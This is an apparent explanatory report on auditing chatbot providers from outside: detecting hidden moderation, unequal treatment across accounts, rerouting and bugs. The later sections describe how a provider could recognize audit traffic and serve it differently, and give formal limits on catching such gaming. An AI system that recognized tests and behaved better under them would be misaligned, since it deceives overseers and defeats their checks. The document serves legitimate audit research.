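Comparing a reply with a reference answer can expose some hidden moderation. In AI Watchman's task, the original page is an exact reference, so any missing or altered sentence is visible. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead called the island an "inalienable part of China". But they left such replies out of their refusal rates because finding them meant reviewing hundreds of candidates by hand.

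For ordinary questions, the auditor can list in advance the facts that any adequate answer must contain. For example, Pan and Xu required an answer about Gao Yu to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. Some answers disputed the question, some avoided the subject, and some invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

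Ranking chatbots by refusals alone makes DeepSeek look more open than it is, because about 22 percent of its responses in Chinese were completely inaccurate. The rate was 8 percent for BaiChuan and 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan's rate is therefore no sign of censorship, but DeepSeek's is well above what ordinary error would explain.

Subject experts can extend this method to questions without a short factual answer. They agree on the essential points before seeing any replies, then grade the replies without knowing which system wrote each one. Asking each question repeatedly separates accidental omissions from systematic ones. If a point appears in 18 of 20 answers from the API but in only 8 of 20 from the app, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.2 percent of the time.

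Experts can find only omissions they thought to look for. They may also miss poor reasoning in an answer that mentions every point. To recognize the hidden weakening that Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5, graders would have needed to know what good advice on training a large model looks like.

### Why companies don't publish the exact rules

Auditors would have less to reconstruct if companies published their rules in full. Companies describe prohibited subjects and training methods in general terms but, as Lipphardt and colleagues note, don't disclose most technical details. One likely reason is that companies worry people will reword forbidden requests until they get through, which an exact list of triggers would make easier. The same worry was behind Anthropic's hidden Fable 5 safeguard.

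A company has a good reason to keep a weapons classifier's threshold secret, because publishing it could help people evade the filter. That reason is much weaker for questions about how to vote or for an encyclopedia page on the history of abortion, where the company could name the restricted subjects without revealing how its filter detects them. For refusals that a model learned in training, the company may have no exact rule to publish, but it could still publish refusal rates by subject and language, which outsiders could then check.

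## Comparing accounts to find unequal treatment

An auditor who measures refusals through a single account can't tell whether other people get the same treatment. The auditor has to compare accounts and make sure that any difference comes from who the users appear to be, rather than from chance, timing or the users' own behavior. Researchers who audit search engines, advertising and recommender systems have worked on this problem for more than a decade.

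### Lessons from search, advertising and recommendations

Before online platforms existed, social scientists tested for discrimination by sending pairs of otherwise similar people, one Black and one white, to apply for the same job or apartment. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed similar tests for platforms and described five designs. Auditors can read the platform's code, survey its users, send automated requests and record the results, create sock puppet accounts that imitate users, or recruit real users to run the tests. Chatbot companies don't publish the code for the whole system they run, users rarely know what answers other people get, and plain automated requests don't vary who is asking. Most questions about unequal treatment therefore require sock puppet accounts or real users.

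Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2013) separated personalization from noise in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They had 200 people search Google through software that also ran each search, at the same moment, from two control sessions with no history. The two controls should have received identical results, so any difference between them was noise. The users' results differed from the controls' more than the controls' differed from each other, by an average of 11.7 percent of results. Comparing the users only with one another would have counted the noise as personalization. When the researchers tested possible causes with accounts they had created, only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect.

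Chatbot auditors can also set up identical accounts to measure noise. Wang and colleagues compared three matching accounts each for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scores on the social-bias questions differed by at most 3.2 points between the ChatGPT accounts described earlier, 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.6 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. These accounts were created for the study with memory turned off, so the small gaps are not evidence that long-time users get equal treatment.

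Auditors need to assign traits at random to find out which one causes a difference in treatment. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) presents AdFisher, a tool that controls simulated browsers. In one experiment, AdFisher randomly set the gender on Google's ad settings page to male for some browsers and female for others. All the browsers visited job sites, and AdFisher then collected the ads they received. Ads for a coaching service that promised high-paying jobs appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

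Because advertising changes constantly, AdFisher ran the browsers in batches and compared only those in the same batch. A machine-learning program searched part of the data for the ads that best distinguished the two groups, and a permutation test checked whether the distinction held in the rest. This let the researchers find differences they hadn't predicted without testing a pattern on the data that had suggested it. A chatbot auditor could split the answers the same way to look for unexpected differences in wording or advice.

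When the researchers repeated the job-ad experiment in July, the ads appeared only 48 times, though always to male browsers. Random assignment also couldn't show whether Google or an advertiser was responsible for the difference. In another experiment, visits to websites about substance abuse led to ads for a rehab center, but Google's settings page, which is supposed to display the interests Google has inferred, did not change. Likewise, an auditor should not assume that the list of memories a chatbot shows its user includes all the information the company uses.

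Unequal treatment can arise without anyone choosing it. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), researchers bought job ads on Facebook and targeted them all at the same broad audience. In the most extreme cases, 90 percent of the people shown ads for lumber jobs were men, and 85 percent of those shown ads for supermarket cashiers were women. Users' reactions to the ads might have caused this, so the researchers also ran ads with images so transparent that people could not see them, but software could recognize them. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was using the images to predict who would be interested.

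A chatbot's router could develop a similar bias. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router partly on when users switched models by hand, so people who rarely switch could end up with weaker models even if nobody intended it. If that happened, an auditor looking for a written rule about such users wouldn't find one.

Audits of recommender systems have to separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own taste. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this with the viewing histories of 125 people. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from their history. One account then continued with the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation. The researchers scored each video's partisanship on a scale where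 zero is neutral. In their regression, the real viewing was 0.029 more partisan than the top recommendations, and the gap grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history. YouTube's recommendations therefore seem to have moderated what these people watched.

If a chatbot gives teachers longer answers than truck drivers, it may be responding to their occupation, or teachers may ask longer questions. An auditor can separate these explanations by setting up accounts with identical histories but different stated occupations, then sending the same questions from each.

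### Changing one trait at a time

To apply these designs to a chatbot, the auditor picks one trait, assigns it at random and keeps everything else the same.

| Trait | What the auditor changes | What else might change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | One sentence about the user | Length of the prompt, so the control needs a neutral sentence |
| Dialect | Grammar of the question | Formality, spelling and swearing |
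| Language | Translation of the question | Exact meaning, and how well the model knows the language |
| Age signal | Birth date given at sign-up | The company's guess from other signals, such as hours of use |
| Region | Location of the internet address | Local law and the features on offer |
| Plan | Free or paid subscription | The model, if the company gives each plan a different one |
| Memory | Stored facts or past conversations | Amount of text the model has to read |

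An auditor can signal identity, dialect or language in the message itself, so one account can send versions that differ in that trait, in separate chats with memory off. Anything specific to that account then affects both versions equally. Age signals, regions, subscription plans and memories are tied to the account, so testing them requires several accounts in each group. The auditor should set up all the accounts in the same way before randomly assigning the traits.

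A comparison meant to vary only dialect can easily vary a second trait too. Earlier researchers often used a collection of tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that the translators had also made the tweets more formal and removed much of the swearing. In more than 10 percent of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation. A model that gives worse responses to swearing would therefore appear biased against the dialect.

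### Traits people state and traits companies infer

The quickest way to test for unequal treatment is to mention a trait of the user in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, which it often does. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that models gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users revealed their identity deliberately or only through implicit cues.

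But someone who writes "I am Black" at the end of a question about movies seems to be asking the model to take their race into account. Most people don't mention their race when they ask for a movie recommendation, so a company could treat them differently only by using what it has stored or guessed about them. Companies are storing more about their users. According to *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), a report by the think tank ITIF, ChatGPT's memory began to draw on past conversations in 2025, and Google introduced features in 2026 that connect Gemini to a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube.

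In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues measured how much tests using real people's accounts differ from tests that simulate users through the API. In April and May 2025 they recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants turned personalization on, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. The researchers also put the questions to the same models through the API, adding either a name typical of one group or an instruction such as "Keep in mind that I am Black".

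With the explicit instruction, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100 percent of supposedly Black users and 6 percent of supposedly white ones, and *Little Women* to every woman and no men. In the real accounts, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one person out of 400, although half of the 400 were Black. An auditor who relied on such prompts would have concluded that ChatGPT chose movies based on users' race and gender, when it hardly did.

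The researchers registered 22 comparisons between groups in advance, and most showed no significant difference in the real accounts. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods. There was some preliminary evidence that the cards suggested to men had slightly higher annual fees and that the neighborhoods suggested to them had slightly higher incomes.

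The lack of other findings is stronger evidence against large differences than against small ones. With 200 men and 200 women per chatbot, a single comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in how often the groups receive a common recommendation only if that difference is at least about 14 percentage points. Correcting for many comparisons raises this threshold.

Inferred traits can also be wrong. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. An auditor who groups people by their actual traits could therefore miss unequal treatment based on wrong guesses about them.

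A chatbot's answers about what information it has on a user are unreliable. ChatGPT told 39 percent of participants who had entered their name in its settings that it didn't know their name. Among participants who had not entered one, it gave a name 24 percent of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

### Dialect in Amazon's shopping assistant

Unlike race or age, dialect is visible in every message, so a chatbot can serve some people worse without storing or guessing anything about them. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus for this. They used a program based on linguists' records to rewrite shoppers' questions in five English dialects. They also produced versions without capitals or punctuation and versions with typing errors, making 720 prompts in all. They sent each prompt once from a new account, because Rufus consistently gave the same response to repeated prompts.

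Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. Much of the problem came from product questions that left out the verb "is", as African American and Singaporean English often do. Rufus got 25 of 36 such questions wrong (69 percent), searching for other products instead of answering. It got 6 of 108 wrong (6 percent) when the question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?"

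Rufus probably mistook a phrase without a verb for a list of search terms. That would be a technical fault without hostile intent, but the shopper still doesn't find out whether the jacket is washable. The result is unusually useful to the company because it shows exactly what to fix.

The prompts are variants of a smaller number of questions, so they provide less evidence than 144 unrelated questions would. This probably doesn't matter much for the main result, because the gap between 6 and 69 percent is so large. The rewriting program is a greater concern. It changed some prompts very little and left many of those in Chicano English identical to the original, so finding no difference for that dialect would be weak evidence of equal treatment. Harvey and colleagues also caution that their audit shows bias against text in a dialect, and that showing bias against its speakers would require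 prompts those speakers had written.

### Real accounts compared with the API

Individual users may get very different answers even when groups get similar ones on average. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared answers from 800 people's ChatGPT and Gemini accounts with answers from the API, where the model knows nothing about the user. The participants appear to be the same people as in *Personalization Double Binds*, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

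When the researchers asked for five company recommendations, the API included Tesla 93 percent of the time, but only 35 percent of real accounts received that suggestion. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 percent. On one multiple-choice medical question, the real accounts received all four possible answers, including some that the API never gave. The researchers had chosen benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, so most questions would show less disagreement.

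Personalization may not explain the whole gap, because apps and APIs can give different answers even when memory is off. The app's hidden instructions could account for some of the drop in Tesla recommendations. To isolate personalization, the researchers would have needed a third group, made up of fresh accounts in the same apps. If the apps had recommended Tesla to those accounts 50 percent of the time, for example, only 15 points of the 58-point gap would have been due to personalization.

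Wang, Ho and Koyejo also simulated users through the API, which leaves out the app's hidden instructions. They gave the model either an unrelated person's past conversations or a short profile of the user, then asked 514 exam questions. When given past conversations, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer on 23 percent of the questions that it had not given in ten ordinary runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any ordinary run. An account's history can therefore affect accuracy as well as matters of taste, although a stranger's conversations may distract a model more than the user's own.

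### Refusals and age

Chatbots could also refuse some people more often than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) by putting short user biographies before exam questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 percent of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. The model is long out of date, and the biographies stated users' traits outright, which can exaggerate differences in treatment. An auditor repeating the test on a current app would do better to store the facts in the account's memory and compare two biographies of equal length.

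OpenAI openly treats ChatGPT accounts differently based on the user's predicted age, as described earlier. An auditor can therefore measure how often OpenAI mistakes adults for teenagers, and what those adults lose, without first proving that the practice exists.

Sock puppet accounts are poorly suited to measuring the error rate. A new account can't imitate one with three years of history, and account age is one of the signals OpenAI uses. The auditor would have to recruit adults whose ages are known and ask whether OpenAI has ever moved them to the version for teenagers. If it had moved 30 of 1,000, the error rate would be 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 4 percent. The auditor could then check whether the errors fall mainly on certain people, such as night-shift workers, whose hours of use may look unusual. To measure what misclassified adults lose, the auditor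 could send the same harmless questions from accounts in both versions.

### Sock puppets, AI-driven accounts and data donation

Traditional sock puppet accounts follow a script, which makes them easy to control but unlike real people. Researchers have recently begun using language models to operate the accounts. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 such accounts for 10 to 16 days each. GPT-4.1 read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the imaginary user would watch and like it. In tests against human labels, the model recognized a video's topic at least 95 percent of the time and its stance at least 90 percent of the time. TikTok banned none of the accounts, but other companies might ban such accounts or sue the researchers.

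*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that separates the effects of what users do from the effects of who they appear to be. The researchers wrote 14 personas and created 80 accounts on X for each. GPT-4o operated all 80 from the same description, so they followed the same rules of behavior. Twenty displayed the persona's own details. Of the other three sets of 20, one displayed a different age, one a different gender and one a different location. If X showed one of these sets different posts from the first 20, the cause had to be the changed detail or chance.

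Averaged over all personas, the displayed traits had almost no effect. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5 percent level, and neither remained so after correction for multiple tests. But effects in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out in the averages. When the researchers analyzed each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. This excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three changed sets for each persona share one comparison group, so the estimates are not independent. Joint tests for each type of content also showed differences, but Morosini and colleagues present this part of their work as exploratory. A chatbot auditor who finds no average effect of age should still check whether, for instance, a younger age matters only for people who ask about health.

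An AI-driven account reacts to what the chatbot writes, so a small early difference between two accounts can make their conversations diverge. After 20 turns, the auditor may be comparing answers to different questions. A good compromise is to let the AI build up a realistic history for each account, then ask every account the same fixed questions in new chats.

In data donation, real users give researchers copies of their conversations or account data. This is the only one of these methods that shows what people experience, and it could help estimate how common rerouting is in ordinary traffic. But donated conversations are hard to compare because everybody asks different things. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues avoided this by paying participants $12 an hour to ask standard questions in their own accounts. They limited the survey to 13 questions because many people dropped out of longer versions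 in pilot tests.

Some of those volunteers shared the facts ChatGPT had stored about them. These included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children, who had not agreed to take part. The researchers kept this material private and published only cleaned lists of recommendations, without the surrounding text. People with sensitive histories may be the least willing to volunteer, even though a company might treat them most differently.

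| | Scripted sock puppets | AI-driven accounts | Data donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low | Moderate, but accounts are usually new | High, though volunteers may be untypical |
| Cost | Low once the software works | Higher, because a model must choose every action | Highest per answer, because people need payment |
| Privacy | No real user's data | No real user's data | Serious risk to volunteers and people they mention |
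| Control | Traits and messages | Traits, but only partly the messages | Questions at most |

Combining two of these methods is often best. The auditor can first look for differences among real users, then try to reproduce them with sock puppets that differ in only one trait. If a difference does not appear among the sock puppets, the real users' behavior or another trait may have caused it.

### Why 1,000 messages can count as 168

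Messages from one account tend to resemble one another, because they share its history, its settings and any experiment to which the company has assigned it. Statisticians call this clustering. If each account sends m messages and r is the correlation between messages from the same account, then

effective number of messages = total messages / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Suppose ten accounts send 100 messages each and r is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. If the average refusal rate is 20 percent, even a correlation of 0.05 means that individual accounts' rates typically differ from that average by about 9 percentage points.

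| Accounts | Messages from each | Effective number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 168 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 196 |
| 50 | 20 | 513 |
| 100 | 10 | 690 |

Sending ten times as many messages from the same ten accounts barely raises the effective number of messages, which cannot exceed 200 however many those accounts send. Spreading the original 1,000 messages over 100 accounts quadruples the effective number.

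An auditor who ignores clustering will raise far too many false alarms. A test designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a rate of about 42 percent when comparing two groups of accounts like those in the first row. In the earlier example, detecting a rise in refusals from 2 to 4 percent required 1,140 independent messages per group. With a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 6,800 messages from 68 accounts at 100 messages per account, or about 1,650 messages from 165 accounts at ten messages per account.

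The true correlation depends on the chatbot and the accounts, so the auditor should first estimate it from identical accounts. Wang and colleagues compared three ChatGPT accounts, and their results imply a correlation below 0.01, but three accounts are too few for a reliable estimate. The correlation could easily be much higher for accounts with memory on and long histories.

A permutation test handles clustering well if the auditor shuffles whole accounts between groups rather than individual messages, but it needs enough accounts. There are only 20 ways to divide six accounts into two groups of three, so even if every account in one group does worse than every account in the other, the two-sided p-value is 10 percent. With five accounts in each group, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.8 percent.

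Clustering is much less of a problem when each account sends both versions of a prompt, as in a test of dialect, because differences between accounts largely cancel out. The auditor then mainly needs enough different questions.

### Adaptation, unequal treatment and discrimination

When an audit proves that a chatbot treats accounts differently, the difference may be what users want. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked another 1,200 people about 60 questions someone might put to a chatbot. Two-thirds wanted a personalized answer about what to make for dinner, but only 21 percent wanted one about a piece of Python code. Black participants were more likely than white participants to want answers that took race into account, and also more worried about stereotypes. Because the same people can both want personalization and fear it, an auditor can't determine whether a particular difference is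 welcome by asking whether a group likes personalization.

Separating the content of an answer from its quality helps auditors identify unequal treatment. A vegetarian and a meat eater can get different recipes without either getting worse service. A shopper is treated worse if their grammar leads Rufus to ignore the question, as is a user who gets more factual errors, needless refusals or a weaker model than the plan promises. Graders who don't know which account received an answer can score these problems. Some cases are hard to judge, such as simpler explanations for a person the chatbot takes to be less educated, which could be considerate or condescending.

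Whether worse service is unlawful discrimination depends on the country, the trait and the subject of the conversation. Companies can generally charge more for a better model, because a subscription plan isn't a protected trait like race or gender. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that target people by race or gender, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts discrimination in lending. Gemini's different recommendations to men and women are therefore more worrying for neighborhoods and credit cards than for haircuts. But Wang, Beeghly and colleagues note that it's unclear how these laws apply to chatbot recommendations that aren't advertisements.

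Intent matters less to an auditor than it may to a court. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish direct discrimination, which treats people differently because of their group, from indirect discrimination, in which the same rule disadvantages one group. Rufus's behavior seems closer to indirect discrimination, since it would probably misread the same sentence from anyone. Comparing accounts with different profiles but identical messages would not have revealed the problem, because the disadvantage comes from how people write. An auditor therefore has to test the effects of both what a company knows about its users and how those users word their questions.

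## Finding the cause and dealing with providers that recognize tests

A statistical test can show that two sets of answers differ, but not why. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a reseller that has substituted a model from one that has added a search tool to the right model. To find the cause, the auditor has to collect more answers, using probes that should give different results depending on which explanation is correct.

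### Separating rival explanations

The table pairs explanations that are easy to confuse.

| Rival explanations | Follow-up check |
|---|---|
| Occasional rerouting or new weights | Put several questions in each message. With rerouting, most messages get all the old model's answers and a few get all the substitute's. With new weights, every message shows the same new pattern. |
| New weights or hidden instructions | Repeat KBF's questions about half-remembered facts, since only a new model is likely to change the answers. |
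| Hidden instructions or a changed setting | Try each change through the API and see which brings the answers closer to the app's. Inside the app there is often no way to tell. |
| A tool or the model | Turn the tool off, or ask questions for which it is no help. |
| Hardware or the model | Compare hosts that run the same model on different machines. A hardware fault should appear only at some of them. |
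| An experiment on some accounts (an A/B test) or a change for everyone | Send the same probes from many matched accounts. An experiment should split them into groups that stay the same from day to day. |
| An experiment or a conversation stuck on a faulty server | Start new chats from the affected account. An experiment usually follows the account, while a bad server may not. |
| An outage or a routing policy | Read the status page, count error messages and repeat the test after the service recovers. |
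| A bug or a policy | No reliable check from outside. Garbled text suggests a bug, because no company gains from it. |

If a company moves every message to a model that nobody outside has seen, these checks can't distinguish complete rerouting from new weights, because both predict the same answers. Companies also change several things at once, so confirming one cause doesn't rule out another.

### Anthropic's three bugs

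In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse or erratic. Anthropic later explained the causes, so auditors can compare them with what an outsider could have inferred. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). At first the error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers, and the share rose, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

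About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after a request reached a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose a routing error affects 1 percent of messages and everyone sends 20. If each message is misrouted independently, about 18 percent of people will have at least one misrouted message, but only about one in a thousand will have three or more. If each person instead has one conversation that stays on one server, 1 percent of people will have all 20 messages misrouted and the rest will have none, so users may give conflicting but accurate accounts of the same service.

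Stickiness also affects how to design a test, because sending hundreds of messages in one conversation would have been little better than sending one. At a share of 0.8 percent, an auditor would have needed about 373 separate conversations for a 95 percent chance of encountering the error at least once. At a share of 16 percent, 18 would have been enough.

The error was much rarer on other companies' platforms. It peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Nothing in the postmortem suggests that another model was answering, but an auditor who compared Anthropic's own API with Bedrock at the end of August might have found a real difference and accused one of the services of substituting a different model.

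The other two bugs appeared in late August on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that run Claude. A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had syntax errors. An auditor who saw those symptoms could reasonably have suspected a technical fault.

The compiler bug was far harder to recognize. Before a model draws its next token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. Anthropic's software did this with a shortcut that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the problem until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work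 perfectly once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's internal tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely change. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and the reports they did receive contradicted one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change made that day. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. InfoQ quotes criticism from the Hacker News commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

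In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. But auditors can't count on getting an explanation like this one. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail (quoted in Willison, 2025).

It published another explanation in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three causes, none of them in the model's weights:

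| Change | Dates | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and probably faster use of message allowances |
| A hidden instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

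The API was unaffected, so running the same coding tasks through it would have pointed to the product around the model as the cause. Comparing a fresh session with one resumed after an hour might have exposed the deletion bug, though Anthropic's own staff had trouble reproducing it because two unrelated changes hid it. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3 percent drop on one test only when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

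Even a sincere denial may cover less, or hold for a shorter time, than a reader would assume. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The bugs are consistent with that, since stray Thai characters would not save money. The April statement was broader: "We never intentionally degrade our models." Yet Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning default, trading some intelligence for speed, and had announced the change inside the product. Less than seven weeks after the April statement, it released Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers.

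### How much to claim

An auditor who finds a difference should decide which of four claims the evidence supports.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The answers differ | A planned comparison with a reference, showing a larger difference than a same-against-same comparison does |
| The answers match another known model | A fingerprint that fits that model clearly better than the claimed one, tested under several settings |
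| The provider made a false claim | Strong evidence of what it served, and a dated copy of what it promised for that product and plan |
| The provider intended it | Internal messages, program code, testimony or an admission |

Zhang and colleagues made similar distinctions in their audit of unofficial resellers. They treated differences in accuracy or speed as evidence only that an endpoint did not reproduce the official one. They raised possible substitution only when a fingerprint matched a specific other model, and cautioned that even a match supports substitution without proving it. When a reseller sold such an endpoint under another name, they called this a "deceptive model claim", but added that the term doesn't establish intent. Most readers will think "deceptive" implies intent, so "inaccurate" would be a safer word.

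The third claim is harder to establish against a large chatbot company than against a reseller, because the company's terms may allow fallbacks. The auditor has to show that the company's promise ruled out what happened. If the company silently degraded the service, there may be no other model to match the answers to, so the auditor needs repeated evidence that the answers were weaker than the company had promised.

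Outside testing can almost never establish intent. An accident becomes less plausible if, for example, the practice saves money and continues for months after the auditor reports it, but neglect would still explain that. Auditors should also be careful about when they contact providers. Zhang and colleagues did not approach the resellers during the study because doing so could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

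### When the provider recognizes the auditor

All these methods assume that the auditor gets the same treatment as everyone else. A similar assumption failed in emissions tests of Volkswagen cars. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognize a laboratory emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

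Cheating on tests would be easier for a chatbot company than it was for Volkswagen in one respect, because every test runs on the company's own servers. Volkswagen had to install its software in cars that other people owned and that engineers could take apart. A chatbot company can change its routing for a single message, and the auditor has only the answer to examine.

A closer parallel comes from Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta had learned which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up, so the platform looked cleaner to the regulators than it otherwise would have.

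Cai and colleagues describe how a model provider could do something similar. The provider would compare each incoming prompt with a list of known test questions, either word for word or by similarity of meaning. It would send suspected tests to the genuine model or return a saved answer, including log probabilities, and send everything else to the cheaper model. It could also substitute the cheaper model less often when an account's behavior looks like an audit, for instance because the account keeps repeating a prompt. Cai and colleagues present this as a threat to plan for and don't report catching a company doing it.

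Recognizing test traffic can also distort an audit's results even when the provider isn't trying to deceive anyone. Automated defenses may slow down an account that sends hundreds of similar messages, and risky requests can trigger extra checks on a whole account, as in Codex. An auditor might then be treated worse than the public and overestimate how common rerouting is.

### The formal limits

If a company knows which messages come from the auditor and what the auditor will calculate from the answers, it can choose answers that pass. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one way of sending questions cannot then detect any manipulation that keeps the result within the permitted limit, because the auditor has nothing to compare the answers with. A pass therefore certifies only the interface the auditor used, and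 the service behind it may behave differently.

Most of this theory concerns systems simpler than chatbots, which make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares the approval rates of two groups, and the provider fails if the gap exceeds a tolerance. Godinot and colleagues show that to pass, a cheating provider has to change at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

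answers, rounded up. With 200 people in each group and a gap one percentage point too large, that is 0.01 × 200, or two answers out of 400.

The auditor could include some canaries, which are questions whose proper answers the auditor already knows. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognized, the chance of catching at least one change is

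1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

If two in 400 answers are changed and the provider never recognizes the canaries, the chance that at least one of 20 canaries is changed is about 10 percent. With 200 canaries, it is still only 63 percent.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how much such prior knowledge can help. The auditor tests whether the answers are fair and whether they are believable, meaning close enough to a set of labeled examples that the auditor holds. If the provider knows those examples, it can always look both fair and honest. At least one set of answers must pass both tests, because otherwise the auditor would know the result before asking anything. A provider that knows both tests can find such a set and return it.

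Keeping the examples secret restores some protection. The provider must then guess, and its best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as possible. The chance of catching it depends on how far the auditor's examples are from the nearest fair set of answers, relative to the error the auditor tolerates. If the examples are already fair, the distance and the chance are both zero, and the chance rises toward certainty as the distance approaches the tolerance.

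Providers can game audits more easily when their models are more flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a provider with a large-capacity model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and that regulators should therefore get more than black-box access. This may apply to chatbots, which run on some of the largest models, but the proofs don't directly cover free-form text.

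Godinot and colleagues propose a partial solution for a regulator that can force the provider to take part. The provider answers many more questions than the auditor intends to use, and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a secret selection through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. Since the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, it has to falsify many more of them. By the formula above, removing a one-point gap across 4,000 questions in two equal groups requires changing at least 20 answers instead of two.

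This hides which answers the auditor reads, but not that an audit is taking place. A chatbot company could run its best model on all 4,000 questions and go back to the cheaper one afterwards. To catch that, the auditor would need many answers collected from ordinary accounts at about the same time.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead trains a detector to recognize a single dishonest answer, in which the developer returns the model's response to a different question. The models in that experiment are far simpler than a chatbot and make yes-or-no decisions from five numbers.

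### Making an audit harder to recognize

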